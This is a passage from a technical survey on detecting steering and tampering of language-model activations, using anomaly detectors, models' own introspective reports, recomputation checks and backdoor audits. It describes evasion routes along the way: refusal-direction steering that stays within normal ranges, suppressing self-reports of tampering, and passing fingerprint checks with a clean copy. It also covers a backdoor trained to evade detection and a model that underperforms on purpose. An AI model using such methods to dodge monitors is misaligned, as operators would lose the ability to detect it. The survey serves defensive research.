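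The choice of outliers strongly affected the results. When Hendrycks and colleagues made outliers by adding noise to normal images, the classifier memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting anything new. Using CIFAR-10 as the outliers for CIFAR-100 hardly helped either. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, increasing the number of outlier categories from 10 to 30 raised the area under the precision–recall curve from 78.5% to 85.1%, but increasing it to 50 added only 0.2 points. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2021) likewise reports that training generative detectors on perturbed inputs fails for some outlier datasets.

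This suggests training an activation monitor on many methods of tampering rather than on more vectors made by one method. Fonseca Rivera and Africa's 500 training concepts varied in content, but their vectors were all computed by the same subtraction. The failure with noise also makes it doubtful that training on random vectors alone would produce a general detector, although nobody seems to have run the equivalent experiment on activations.

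The benefit of outlier exposure, which trains a model on example outliers, can be narrow. In a small experiment in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the example outliers. It recognised bottles and cans, which resemble cups, as outliers, but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. They also found that outlier exposure reduced a model's accuracy on altered but legitimate images by over 10%.

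### Near, far and adjacent shifts

*OpenOOD* (2022), the original version of the benchmark, separates near outliers from far ones. Near outliers show different things from the training images but in a similar style, while far outliers also differ in style. For a model trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 images are near outliers and handwritten digits are far ones.

Li and colleagues' results show how much the distinction matters. They tested classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, against photographs from other categories (near) and pictures of textures (far). These are the detection rates at a false-alarm rate of 5%, with the classifier's highest raw score for any label as the measure of normality:

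| Model | Near outliers | Far outliers |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 20% | 46% |
| ViT-B/16 DINO | 24% | 65% |
| ViT-G/14 DINOv2 | 55% | 66% |

The last model is much larger and was trained on far more images, which narrowed the gap, but it still missed almost half of the near outliers.

A detector can fail to flag inputs that look very different from its training data to a person. In Hendrycks and colleagues' tests, a generative model trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 0.52 for detecting CIFAR-100 images and only 0.16 for house numbers. Outlier exposure raised these figures to 0.69 and 0.76.

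Benchmarks have since added finer grades of difficulty. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) introduces "adjacent" outliers, which share as many features as possible with normal data, such as the same face with a different expression. According to the paper, existing near and far benchmarks don't provide enough assurance of safety where normal data and outliers overlap this much. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) adds an "extreme" category at the easy end. A single average over these categories can hide poor performance on the hardest ones, so a buyer should ask for separate figures for each category.

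Weak steering is probably closest to the adjacent case, because it adds a vector but leaves the prompt, topic and style unchanged. Detecting jailbreaks or strange text is more like detecting far outliers.

Li and colleagues also tested a ready-trained language model, BART, that judges whether one sentence follows from another. They gave it the same task with sentences from image captions, which its training data didn't include. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, confidence-based detectors flagged 4–5% of the new examples, which is no better than guessing. On a question-answering dataset, the paper's results table lists detection rates of 12–17%, but its text implies at most 8%. Flagging the captions may not be desirable, since a model can often do a familiar task well on unfamiliar sentences.

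### Unusual is not the same as tampered

Distance-based detectors test whether an input's features are far from those in the training data, and confidence-based detectors test whether the model is unsure of the label. Li and colleagues object that neither tests whether the input came from a different source, and they argue that no adjustment to the scores can fix this.

For tampering, the quantity that a designer really wants is the ratio

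$$\frac{p(h \mid \text{tampered})}{p(h \mid \text{clean})},$$

which also underlies the matched filter. An anomaly detector based on density estimates only the bottom half. In effect, it assumes that tampered activations are spread evenly over the whole space, and rescaling the activations changes what "evenly" means.

Li and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which clean data have a mean of 0, outliers have a mean of 2 and both have a standard deviation of 1. A detector based on a perfect model of the clean data flags values far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of about 0.86. Flagging only high values gives 0.92, but a designer would have to know that outliers lie on that side.

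They identify two reasons why distance-based detectors fail, which don't apply equally to activation monitors. First, the model may never have learned the features that distinguish outliers. A classifier trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks gave dogs almost the same features as cats, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from normal images with an AUROC of only 0.54. This is less of a problem for a monitor at the layer of injection, because steering changes the activation itself.

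The other reason is that irrelevant features obscure the useful ones. Keeping only the most useful directions raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the best directions for one set of outliers made detection worse for others. The same difficulty applies fully to an activation monitor that has to cover 4,096 dimensions at once.

Garov and Chaudhuri partly answer the objection by suggesting that practical detectors may succeed because real data are better behaved than the worst cases in the theory. For known methods of tampering, a monitor's designer can also estimate the numerator of the ratio from examples. Li and colleagues accept that examples of outliers help when they represent what the detector will face. Their remaining objection is that an anomaly detector's alarm is only evidence of something unusual. Two examples show how different that can be from tampering.

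Suppose that one request in 10,000 is in Icelandic, and that Icelandic text shifts activations 20 standard deviations from the mean of the mostly English calibration data (both figures are invented). A Mahalanobis detector in 4,096 dimensions, set to a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, would flag 88% of Icelandic requests even with no tampering. The operator might never notice, because the overall false-alarm rate would rise only from 0.100% to 0.109%. A calibration set of 200 random requests, the number that Layerwise Convergence Fingerprinting uses, would have a 98% chance of containing no Icelandic.

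One remedy is to give each language its own mean. The monitor should then measure an activation's distance from the mean for the prompt's language, so it has to read the prompt as well as the activations. Measuring the distance to the nearest mean, as image detectors often do with categories, could miss an attacker who steers an English request with a vector for Icelandic, because the activation may land close to the Icelandic mean and look normal.

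If an attacker shifts an activation by a small amount, six standard deviations, the Mahalanobis detector catches only 0.4% of such shifts at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and its AUROC is roughly 0.61. Whether such a shift would change the model's behaviour depends on its direction, but the *SteeringFrames* attack on the refusal direction shows that a harmful change can stay within the normal range.

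If the attacker adds the same vector at every token, averaging activations across tokens can help. With eight independent activations, the shift in the average would be 17 standard deviations, enough to catch about half of cases. But tokens in the same answer share a topic and a style, so their normal variation cancels out less, and a real monitor would need more than eight. Knowing what the activation should have been for that prompt would help more than averaging over more tokens.

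## Asking the model whether it was tampered with

A language model already computes what is likely given its prompt, so it may have some of the prompt-specific expectations that a separate anomaly detector lacks. Researchers have tested this by changing a model's activations and asking the model whether anything has happened. Most of these models had no training for the task, so every change was new to them.

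### Concept injection

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) tested a range of Claude models. In the prompt, a researcher explains that they can inject "thoughts" into the model's activations and will do so on half of the trials. The researcher then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.

Lindsey made each word's vector by subtracting average activations, nearly the same method Fonseca Rivera and Africa later used to train their detectors. The injection began just before the question and continued through the answer.

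A trial counted as a success only if the model claimed to detect something before naming the concept. The order mattered because a model that had already written "bread" several times could infer the injection from its own text. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the test, succeeded about 20% of the time when the injection was about two-thirds of the way through the network. Lindsey saw no false alarms from the production models in 100 clean trials, which is compatible with a true rate of about 3%.

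The 20% figure probably understates how often the models detected an injection, because they also had to name the concept. But Lindsey got that figure at the layer and strength that worked best, and detection could be less frequent in a real attack, where the attacker chooses both.

Random vectors were much harder to detect. Opus 4.1 reported none until their length matched that of a concept vector at strength 8, four times the strength in the main test. At that length, it reported only 9 out of 100. The model also did poorly when the experiment wasn't explained to it. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only two of the 50 answers suggested that the model had recognised an injected concept.

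### Evidence carriers and gates

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the computation behind these reports in Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model with 62 layers. They injected vectors at layer 37 and studied the later layers with transcoders, which approximate each MLP with a large set of simpler components called features. They describe a process with three steps:

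1. The injected vector activates "evidence carriers", most of them in the layers just after the injection. Each carrier responds more strongly as the push in its preferred direction grows. There are hundreds of thousands of them. Some relate to the injected concept, such as a feature for geological terms that responds to "granite", and others respond to things like interjections.
2. The carriers together suppress "gate" features in layers 45 to 61. On a clean prompt, the gates are active and push the answer towards "no".
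3. If the gates become weak enough, "no" stops being the default and the model can report an injection.

Interventions on the features support this account. When the researchers reset the most important gates to their clean values during an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' values from a steered run into a clean one made the model report an injection up to 25.1% of the time, although nothing had been injected. Removing all the evidence carriers roughly doubled the activity of the main gate, but removing a small group of them had little effect on detection.

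The mechanism can also respond to injections in opposite directions. The researchers took pairs of concepts that Gemma detected well and injected the difference between their vectors, then its reverse. Gemma detected both injections for 23.3% of pairs, whereas a one-sided matched filter would detect at most one injection per pair.

This mechanism is similar to a Mahalanobis detector, which combines departures in many directions into one score. It may also have an advantage, since Lindsey points out that any such mechanism must account for how normal activations change with the prompt. Like other anomaly detectors, it could in principle catch unseen attacks.

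But Gemma's detection rate varied widely by concept. Across 500 concepts, it detected 38% of injections on average. It detected 55 concepts at least 90% of the time, including garlic, which it detected every time. It detected 258 concepts less than 32% of the time, and missed 63 of these, including silk, mirrors and irony, in all 100 attempts. If answers were independent, asking five times would raise the detection rate for a typical concept from 30% to about 83%, but it would probably not help with a concept like silk.

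*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* suggests one reason for the gaps. It tested whether three smaller models could locate an injection among ten positions. A group of 32 attention heads influenced whether a model reported an injection, and one or two heads in a later layer helped select the position. Concepts that the models located accurately changed the first group's input only 8–22% more than other concepts did, but the heads in that group responded to the changes 20–80% more strongly. A large change can therefore go unreported if these heads don't read the direction it affects.

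### Where the ability comes from

Gemma's base version, which has had no training as an assistant, can't do the task. It reported an injection on 42.3% of clean trials and about as often when there was one. To find out which stage of training makes the difference, Macar and colleagues turned to OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers publish a copy of the model from each stage. They also trained their own versions, starting from the copy that had been through supervised fine-tuning:

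| Training | Detection rate minus false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| Developers' supervised fine-tuning | −11.5 points |
| Developers' preference training | +9.8 points |
| Supervised fine-tuning on 5,000 preferred answers | −13.5 points |
| Preference training on 5,000 pairs of answers | +14.4 points |
| The same pairs with preferences assigned at random | +0.6 points |
| The same pairs with preferences reversed | −21.8 points |

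Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate good answers. The preference training here, direct preference optimisation (DPO), teaches it to favour one answer over another. Only DPO made alarms more common on injected trials than on clean ones. It worked to some degree with any subject matter, including maths and code, and the researchers don't know how comparing answers produces this effect. An operator who relies on self-reports should therefore test them again after every model update, even one unrelated to security.

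Models also seem able to detect more tampering than they report by default. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction Gemma uses for refusal, detection at a lower strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. They suggest that refusal training teaches models to deny having internal states. However, removing this direction also makes a model comply with harmful requests, so it is a poor way to protect one.

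A trained bias vector did better. The operator adds this fixed vector at one layer for every input. The researchers trained it on labelled injections of 400 concepts, and on 100 other concepts it raised detection by 74.7 percentage points with no false alarms. The test concepts came from the same recipe as the training ones, so this is only a grade 1 test.

### Detecting something without knowing what

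In larger models, a report of tampering seems to carry little information about which concept was injected. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer for each measure, Qwen detected 53.9% of injections and correctly named 13.9%, while Llama detected 31.7% and named 12.9%. These figures exclude incoherent answers, which strong steering often causes.

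When Qwen detected an injection but named the wrong concept, it guessed "apple" 74.8% of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. The word may just be Qwen's default, since Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97% when asked to "Name a word" with no injection. A default doesn't explain Llama's guesses, because Llama almost never picks "apple" when asked the same thing.

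If the models could read the content of the injection, their wrong guesses should at least be related to it. Lederman and Mahowald also found several ways to separate detection from naming:

- They replaced the model's "Ok." before the question with the injected word, such as "Bread." This improved naming more than detection at every layer.
- They stopped the injection at the end of the question. Qwen detected about as many injections as before, but with injections in the later layers it mentioned the concept much less often.
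- They recorded when each guess appeared. Qwen's wrong guesses came about 12 words into the answer, while correct ones took up to 43 words on average, depending on the layer.

They conclude that the models first detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is. Continued steering helps them guess correctly because it makes them more likely to talk about the concept anyway.

*Latent Introspection* found more information about which concept had been injected in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. When the model was given a list of nine concepts, its internal predictions identified "programming" almost every time and "death" 89% of the time, but never "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald object that steering itself makes the injected concept more probable, so the test doesn't clearly show that the model recognised an injection.

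An alarm that doesn't depend on recognising the concept could help catch unseen attacks, although an analyst shouldn't trust the concept that the model names. But a "content-agnostic" alarm can still miss some concepts, as Gemma's range from 0% to 100% shows. Nearly all the vectors in these experiments also represent ordinary words, although random vectors can do harm too. A security team would most want to know whether a model that was not trained to detect tampering can notice a vector designed to make it comply with harmful requests, but nobody seems to have tested this.

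### Whether injection just makes models say "yes"

Steering might make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question, including one about whether it was steered. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, before any detection training, by comparing how far steering shifted the answer towards "yes" on the detection question and on unrelated questions, such as whether the Moon is made of green cheese. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999 and were almost identical in size. The general shift towards "yes" was therefore enough to explain this model's answers to the detection question, which gave no further evidence that it had detected the steering.

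Larger models don't seem to have such a general bias. Lindsey put 20 unrelated questions to Opus 4.1, all with the correct answer "no", and injection did not increase the number of "yes" answers. Lederman and Mahowald ran 15,000 similar trials on each of their models with much the same result, apart from a few questions. (One was whether Qwen has a special interest in fruits, where "yes" answers reached 22.7%.)

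Qwen gave more false yes answers to questions that resembled the injection prompt. With the injection at layer 30, it claimed to feel that it had hands 29% of the time and agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow 16.3% of the time. Both rates were lower than the rate for the real question in the same layers, which Lederman and Mahowald take as evidence of some real detection. But at many other layers, a steered Qwen reported an injection in a different model about as often as in itself.

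An earlier version of their paper treated a large gap between the two in some layers as evidence that the model has direct access to its own states. They lost confidence in this after finding that the question about the other model used a longer prompt. A similarly long prompt about Qwen itself also produced few reports in the early layers. A short prompt about another model removed much of the gap, but often not all of it.

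Another way to avoid the bias is to ask the model which sentence the injection was in, because a tendency to say "yes" doesn't help it choose between sentences. At its best layer and strength, the 8-billion-parameter Llama chose the right sentence out of five about 88% of the time, so it had information that its yes-or-no answers didn't reveal. With ten sentences, its average accuracy over all layers and strengths was only 16.8%, compared with 10% for guessing. The average matters more to an operator who can't choose the attacker's settings.

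A real monitor must also handle cases with no injection. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* included "none" as an option, and the false-alarm rate depended heavily on the labels for the ten positions. Llama 3.1 8B raised false alarms 3% of the time when the labels were the letters A to J in order, and 87% when they were digits in random order.

The yes-bias is a serious objection to the claim that models introspect, but it matters less if their answers are only used as an alarm. If injection makes a model answer "yes" and it reliably answers "no" in clean runs, the answer distinguishes injected runs from clean ones, whatever the mechanism. Even the question about the cow would have caught 16% of injections at that setting, with no false alarms in the clean trials. An operator could ask several questions with obvious answers and watch for shifts in the probability of "yes".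 This detector would be crude and would miss any vector that didn't shift that probability.

### Unusual prompts and false alarms

*Can LLMs Introspect?* included trials that left the activations unchanged but used a prompt telling the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported these as injections, although they had rarely raised false alarms on ordinary clean trials. Even when given a separate option for manipulated text, both models failed to reliably distinguish it from injections. The paper concludes that the models may be detecting anything irregular, rather than changes to activations in particular.

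*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* replies that detecting an internal change can count as introspection even if the mechanism is a general anomaly detector. An operator doesn't need to settle that dispute, but does need to worry about false alarms. The reported false alarm rates of zero come from clean trials that mostly repeat one short prompt with minor variations, so they may not hold for real traffic, which includes many odd requests.

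Even a trivial change to the prompt can cause a false alarm. Macar and colleagues numbered their trials from 1 to 10 and saw no false alarms, but the label "Trial 30" reliably made Gemma report a thought about apples. A test of self-reports should therefore include a wide range of unusual but harmless prompts.

The test should also check whether the model confuses an injection with its input. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) does this for models that handle images, by asking separately for the main object in the picture and for the injected thought. Its strictest measure of success requires the model to name the injected concept as a thought and not as something in the picture.

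### When the answer hides the signal

A model can contain a detection signal and still answer "no". *Latent Introspection* steered the Qwen model with a vector while it processed the first part of a conversation, then removed the vector and asked the model about it, so the model could rely only on what remained in its key-value cache. With a plain question, the probability of "yes" was 0.2% on clean trials and 0.3% after an injection. Judged by its answers alone, the model seemed to have detected nothing.

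The researchers then used the logit lens, which converts the activations at an intermediate layer into probabilities for the next word, as if that layer were the last. After an injection, the probability of "yes" rose from about layer 48 and approached 100% around layer 60, before the last two or three layers lowered it again. Lederman and Mahowald similarly found that when Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B denied an injection, the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was often at least ten times higher than on clean trials. Injection had the opposite effect on most unrelated questions, so a general bias towards "yes" doesn't explain the difference.

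The right prompt can bring out more of this signal. In *Latent Introspection*, adding a document that explained how a model might access its earlier states raised the probability of "yes" after an injection to 39.9%, compared with 0.8% on clean trials. But nobody can yet predict which prompts will work. Across 24 prompts, accuracy ranged from 50% (guessing) to 84%, and the best prompt combined a vague question about what seemed salient with meaningless filler text. On Llama 3.3 70B, the explanatory document cut accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. The answer format matters too. Macar and colleagues found that a rigid "Detection: Yes/No" format, which an automated monitor would probably need, suppressed detection in Gemma.

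A monitor could avoid some of these problems by reading the middle layers directly. After each response, the operator could copy the key-value cache, add the question and measure the probability of "yes" at a suitable layer. This would add a short computation to each request, and the user would never see it. The monitor would still need a threshold that works on varied, clean requests, and the published experiments don't provide one.

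### Relying on a tampered model

Asking the model also means relying on a system that the attacker may still be changing. Lindsey showed that tampering can mislead a model about its own behaviour. He forced Opus 4.1 to answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Normally the model said the word was an accident. When Lindsey also injected the vector for "bread" into the activations before the answer, the model more often said it had meant the word, and sometimes invented an explanation. An attacker might likewise get a model to say it intended text that it would never have written.

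An intruder who can write to activations could also suppress the model's reports of tampering. Macar and colleagues largely suppressed such reports by resetting the gates, and *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* did so by resetting 32 attention heads, between 2.8% and 4.2% of the total. Macar and colleagues recommend treating self-reports as an auxiliary signal in safety-critical settings.

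Asking a separate, clean copy of the model would stop the attacker from changing the answer while the model produces it. The copy would have to read the original key-value cache instead of rebuilding it from the text. Even then, it would miss a vector added after the last attention layer, which changes the next word but affects the cache only through the text.

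## Checking activations against a trusted recomputation

A clean copy of the model, given the same input and random seed, can recompute the activations that the serving model should have produced. A monitor can then enforce the strict specification described earlier, which catches any large enough change without needing examples of attacks.

### From files to activations

Programs that protect files have long worked this way. *The Design and Implementation of Tripwire* (Kim and Spafford, 1993) describes a Unix tool that computes a short fingerprint of each important file and stores it in a database. The tool later recomputes the fingerprints and reports any that have changed. *Experiences with Tripwire* (Kim and Spafford, 1994) reports that thousands of sites were using it.

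An intruder who can edit the database can defeat the scheme, so Kim and Spafford recommend keeping it on read-only media. They also warn that reports of harmless changes can make the important ones easy to miss. The fingerprints must also be long enough. An attacker could take just 0.42 seconds to find a matching 16-bit fingerprint and disguise a change to the login program, but several weeks of searching on 130 workstations produced no match for a 128-bit one.

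Tripwire can check a system file against a stored fingerprint because the file should stay the same between checks. Activations are new for every request, so a monitor has to compute the expected values each time. Tripwire can also require an exact match, but activations often differ slightly between two untampered runs of a language model on the same input.

The disagreement comes from rounding. Just above 256, bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, can represent only even whole numbers. If a chip rounds after every addition, (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. Different chips and software versions add numbers in different orders, and a single chip may change its order when it handles more requests at once. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing its most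 likely token, and produced 80 different answers.

### Comparing fingerprints of activations

Karvonen and colleagues' method, Activation-DiFR, tolerates small differences:

1. While the model writes its answer, the server records a compressed activation at some of the tokens. It multiplies the activation $a$ by a random matrix $P$, which might reduce 4,096 numbers to 8.
2. Later, a trusted copy of the model reads the prompt and the finished answer in a single pass and produces its own activation $\hat a$ at each of those tokens. Reading is typically three to five times faster per token than writing, because the model can process many tokens in parallel.
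3. The verifier compresses $\hat a$ with the same matrix and measures the distance $\lVert Pa - P\hat a\rVert$.
4. If the average distance over a batch of tokens exceeds a threshold, the verifier raises an alarm.

To set the threshold, the researchers ran each model honestly on different chips and measured the distances that rounding alone produced. They used half the tokens for calibration and half for testing. This method still requires a decision about which runs count as honest. On Qwen3 30B, one common software library deviated about as much as a deliberate misconfiguration, so the researchers left it out of their main honest set.

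The earlier *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) records the 128 largest activations in the last layer once every 32 tokens, using 258 bytes each time. It rejects an answer if more than 38 of the 128 values have the wrong exponent (the part of a number that gives its order of magnitude) or if the remaining digits differ too much. Honest runs had at most 28 wrong exponents and runs with altered prompts had at least 67, so the method made no errors in these tests. But Ong and colleagues chose the thresholds after looking at the same error statistics, so the method could do worse on new data.

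Karvonen and colleagues compared the two methods on a subtle change, storing the key-value cache in 8-bit numbers. The table shows how many bytes per token each method had to record to reach an AUROC of 0.999, counting only thresholds with a false-alarm rate below 1%:

| Model and hardware | Activation-DiFR | TOPLOC |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, same type of chip for both runs | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3 30B, same type of chip for both runs | 0.28 | 0.56 |
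| Qwen3 30B, different types of chip | 7.25 | 32 |

Detecting the same change took far more resources when the check ran on a different type of chip, so an operator should recheck on matching hardware where possible.

Neither paper tested steering, but strong steering should be easy to detect by comparing activations with a trusted recomputation. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) found that switching between two major versions of Nvidia's software changed activations by 1–5% of their length, compared with 75% for Korznikov and colleagues' weakest pushes. In 4,096 dimensions, the idealised Mahalanobis detector catches half of random pushes when they are about 27% of the activation's length, so even a recomputation with a 5% tolerance would be several times more sensitive.

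### Checking the words as well

An intruder who controls the server could steer the model and still pass the fingerprint check by running the finished text through a clean copy and submitting that copy's fingerprints. Karvonen and colleagues therefore recommend also checking how the model chose each token, with a method they call Token-DiFR.

A typical server picks the token $i$ with the highest value of $\ell_i + T g_i$. Here $\ell_i$ is the model's score for the token, $T$ is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is, and $g_i$ is noise generated from the seed. A verifier with the same seed can reproduce the noise and work out which token $\hat t$ the server should have picked. If the answer contains token $t$ instead, the size of the discrepancy is

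$$(\ell_{\hat t} + T g_{\hat t}) - (\ell_t + T g_t).$$

In honest runs, the two tokens agreed more than 98% of the time. This check needs only the text, the seed and the sampling settings, so an intruder can't pass it by submitting clean activations. It can also catch a vector added after the last recorded layer, if the vector changes the answer.

However, steering may change only a few tokens. Once a steered model has begun to comply with a harmful request, a clean copy given the same text may predict most of the same tokens from then on. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a similar problem by making the server choose at random between the two most likely tokens 1% of the time. On Qwen3 30B, the average discrepancy did not detect this, but scores that gave more weight to rare, large discrepancies worked well. A tampering monitor should probably use such a score.

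### How much room the tolerance leaves

An attacker may try to hide a harmful change within the allowance for rounding. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) looks for the smallest changes to activations that alter a model's output. Many of these changes were about as small as ordinary bfloat16 rounding errors, so no threshold could reliably separate the two. With 32-bit numbers, rounding errors were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller, and even the smallest successful changes were clearly larger than them. An attacker would also struggle to find such a change before the user expects an answer, because it requires solving an optimisation problem for the request.

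*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) uses 32-bit numbers and can trace a disagreement to a single operation, such as one matrix multiplication, with agreed inputs, so rounding errors from earlier layers don't enlarge the tolerance. The researchers set each operation's tolerance from differences measured across four types of chip. Attacks designed to stay within these tolerances never succeeded, even when the tolerances were made three times looser. When the researchers instead used tolerances from worst-case rounding theory, which are 100 to 1,000 times looser, up to 2.4% of attacks on Qwen3 8B succeeded.

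Operators may be able to require an exact match instead of setting a tolerance. Cankaya found that ordinary serving software gives bit-for-bit identical results if the second run uses the same type of chip, weights, software versions, batch size and division of work between chips. The exceptions were a few routines that add numbers in whatever order they arrive, which affected some models with compressed weights. Of the conditions that must match, only the batch size changes constantly, and recording it takes one whole number per step. In a test of one attention block, a program that imitates the chips' rounding on ordinary processors also reproduced all 71 million values.

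If recomputation gives exactly the same results, ordinary hashes become usable again, as in Tripwire. A hash of the last layer's activation at the last token can stand in for nearly all the computation that produced it. But the verifier may have to recompute the answer token by token, because processing a text in one pass can round differently from generating it. *Vosti* (2026) presents a serving system that gives identical results either way. The system passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven Llama and Gemma models. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports identical results across three generations of Nvidia chips, though only for the linear layers.

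### Rechecking a sample

Rechecking everything is expensive. Cankaya cites average lengths of about 5,400 tokens for a prompt and 600 for an answer. If reading is three to five times cheaper per token than writing, rechecking such a request costs 71–83% as much as serving it did. Most proposals therefore recheck a random sample. If the operator rechecks each request with probability $r$, and an attacker tampers with $n$ of them, the chance that at least one tampered request is rechecked is

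$$1-(1-r)^n.$$

With $r = 1\%$ and 500 tampered requests, this chance is $1 - 0.99^{500}$, or about 99.3%. With a single tampered request, it is 1%. It reaches 95% at 299 tampered requests.

If an attacker alters a fixed share of requests, the number of rechecks needed doesn't grow with the service's traffic. Cankaya calculates that 3,200 rechecks have a 96% chance of including at least one altered request if 0.1% of requests are altered. Running that many a day would take roughly 30 or more server processors, without specialised chips. On a service with ten million requests a day, 0.1% is 10,000 requests. If the attacker altered only ten, there would be about a 0.3% chance of rechecking any of them.

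The attacker also mustn't know which requests the operator will recheck. *Trusting What You Cannot See* has the server commit to its records before the client chooses what to examine. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a project that trained a model with computing power from untrusted contributors, used TOPLOC and kept contributors from knowing which answers it would check. In *IMMACULATE* (2026), an auditor poses as a customer and asks for proof after receiving an answer. This audit could miss an attack that targeted one real customer.

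Some methods reduce the computation needed for each check. In *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026), the server commits to its activations so that a verifier can recompute selected entries without a specialised chip. This added 0.97% to the server's time and detected 96% of the simulated attacks, compared with 83% for TOPLOC, which checks only the last layer. With a cryptographic proof, the verifier doesn't need to hold the weights, but the proof is slow to produce. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), one inference and its proof took about 13.9 hours for the largest model tested, which had 70 billion parameters, although checking the proof took 46 seconds.

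### When the reference itself is wrong

Recomputation can't reveal a backdoor that the reference shares. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) describes an attack that builds a steering vector into the model's architecture and activates it with a trigger in the input. A second copy of that model would add the same vector. The paper's proposed defence is an anomaly detector that tracks how similar the activations at neighbouring layers are.

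Authorised steering will also set off alarms unless the reference recomputation includes it. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) proposes that the serving system publish a hash of its current steering policy and sign every change. The verifier could then apply the same steering, but a poisoned vector like the one from Aidakhmetov and colleagues would still pass if the operator had approved it.

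Hashing the weight files catches any change made after the first hash. It misses a backdoor that was already in the files, as well as bits flipped in memory after the server loaded them. Recomputing from a clean copy can catch the flipped bits, if they change the activations enough, but not the backdoor.

Looking for an old backdoor requires a different model as the reference. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) start with a public model they assume is clean and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Because these prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, the reference learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. The researchers then run both models on 518 groups of test prompts and rank the groups by how much the two models' activations differ.

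The ranking can point towards a trigger that nobody has guessed. One model produced a Voldemort quote whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter, and ordinary Harry Potter prompts ranked first out of 518 groups. Across eight backdoored models, the rankings were much better than chance. The method also worked well on a model that deliberately underperformed on tests, but it gave only weak signals of political censorship in two Chinese models.

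Haselhorst and colleagues also trained the Harry Potter backdoor to evade the method. They conclude that evasion destroys the backdoor, but their results look less reassuring. In one version, the backdoor still responded to 48% of triggers, while the Harry Potter group fell to 31st place, where an auditor who read only the top ten would miss it. The experiments cover only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the method offers little help in finding a meaningless trigger such as a random string. The researchers caution that a clean result doesn't prove that a model has no backdoor.

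### When a learned monitor is still useful

An operator who has trusted weights and mainly fears an intruder steering much of the traffic may not need a learned monitor. Random rechecks on a separate machine should detect such an attack without assumptions about the steering vector, and an alarm from a recheck is much stronger evidence of tampering than an unusual activation. A customer without the weights can't run these rechecks, which also don't detect hostile prompts.

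A learned monitor is most useful against attacks on a few requests and for stopping an answer before the user sees it. The operator can also use it to choose which requests to recheck. Suppose that a monitor detects half of tampered requests with a 1% false-alarm rate. If the operator rechecks every flagged request and a random 1% of the others, it rechecks about 2% of traffic, but the chance of rechecking any given tampered request is 50.5%, compared with 1% for random rechecks alone. False alarms then use extra computation instead of an analyst's time, and the random rechecks still give some protection against attacks that the monitor can't detect.

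## Setting the alarm threshold when tampering is rare

Nearly every request to a real service involves no tampering, so even a tiny false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than true ones. Researchers often tamper with half or more of their test cases, which hides the problem.

### From error rates to precision

Suppose that tampering affects a share $b$ of requests (the base rate), and that a monitor has a detection rate $D$ and a false-alarm rate $F$. Among $N$ requests, it raises about $NbD$ true alarms and $N(1-b)F$ false ones. Precision, the share of alarms that are true, is therefore

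$$P(\text{tampered} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{bD}{bD + (1-b)F}.$$

By Bayes' theorem, the fraction of alarms that are true is $bD/(bD + (1-b)F)$, where $b$ is the base rate of tampering, $D$ is the monitor's detection rate and $F$ is its false-alarm rate. When tampering is rare, $1-b$ is almost 1, so half of the alarms are true when $F$ is about equal to $bD$. If the base rate is one in a million, even a monitor that catches all tampering needs a false-alarm rate of about one in a million for half of its alarms to be true.

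Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, calculated what share of alarms would be true on a small computer network that writes a million audit records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, so 2 in 100,000 records show an intrusion. With perfect detection and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, about 66% of alarms are true. Lowering the detection rate to 70% only reduces that share to 58%, but raising the false-alarm rate to 1 in 1,000 reduces it to about 2%, even with perfect detection. Axelsson's inputs were educated guesses, and he called for real measurements to replace them.

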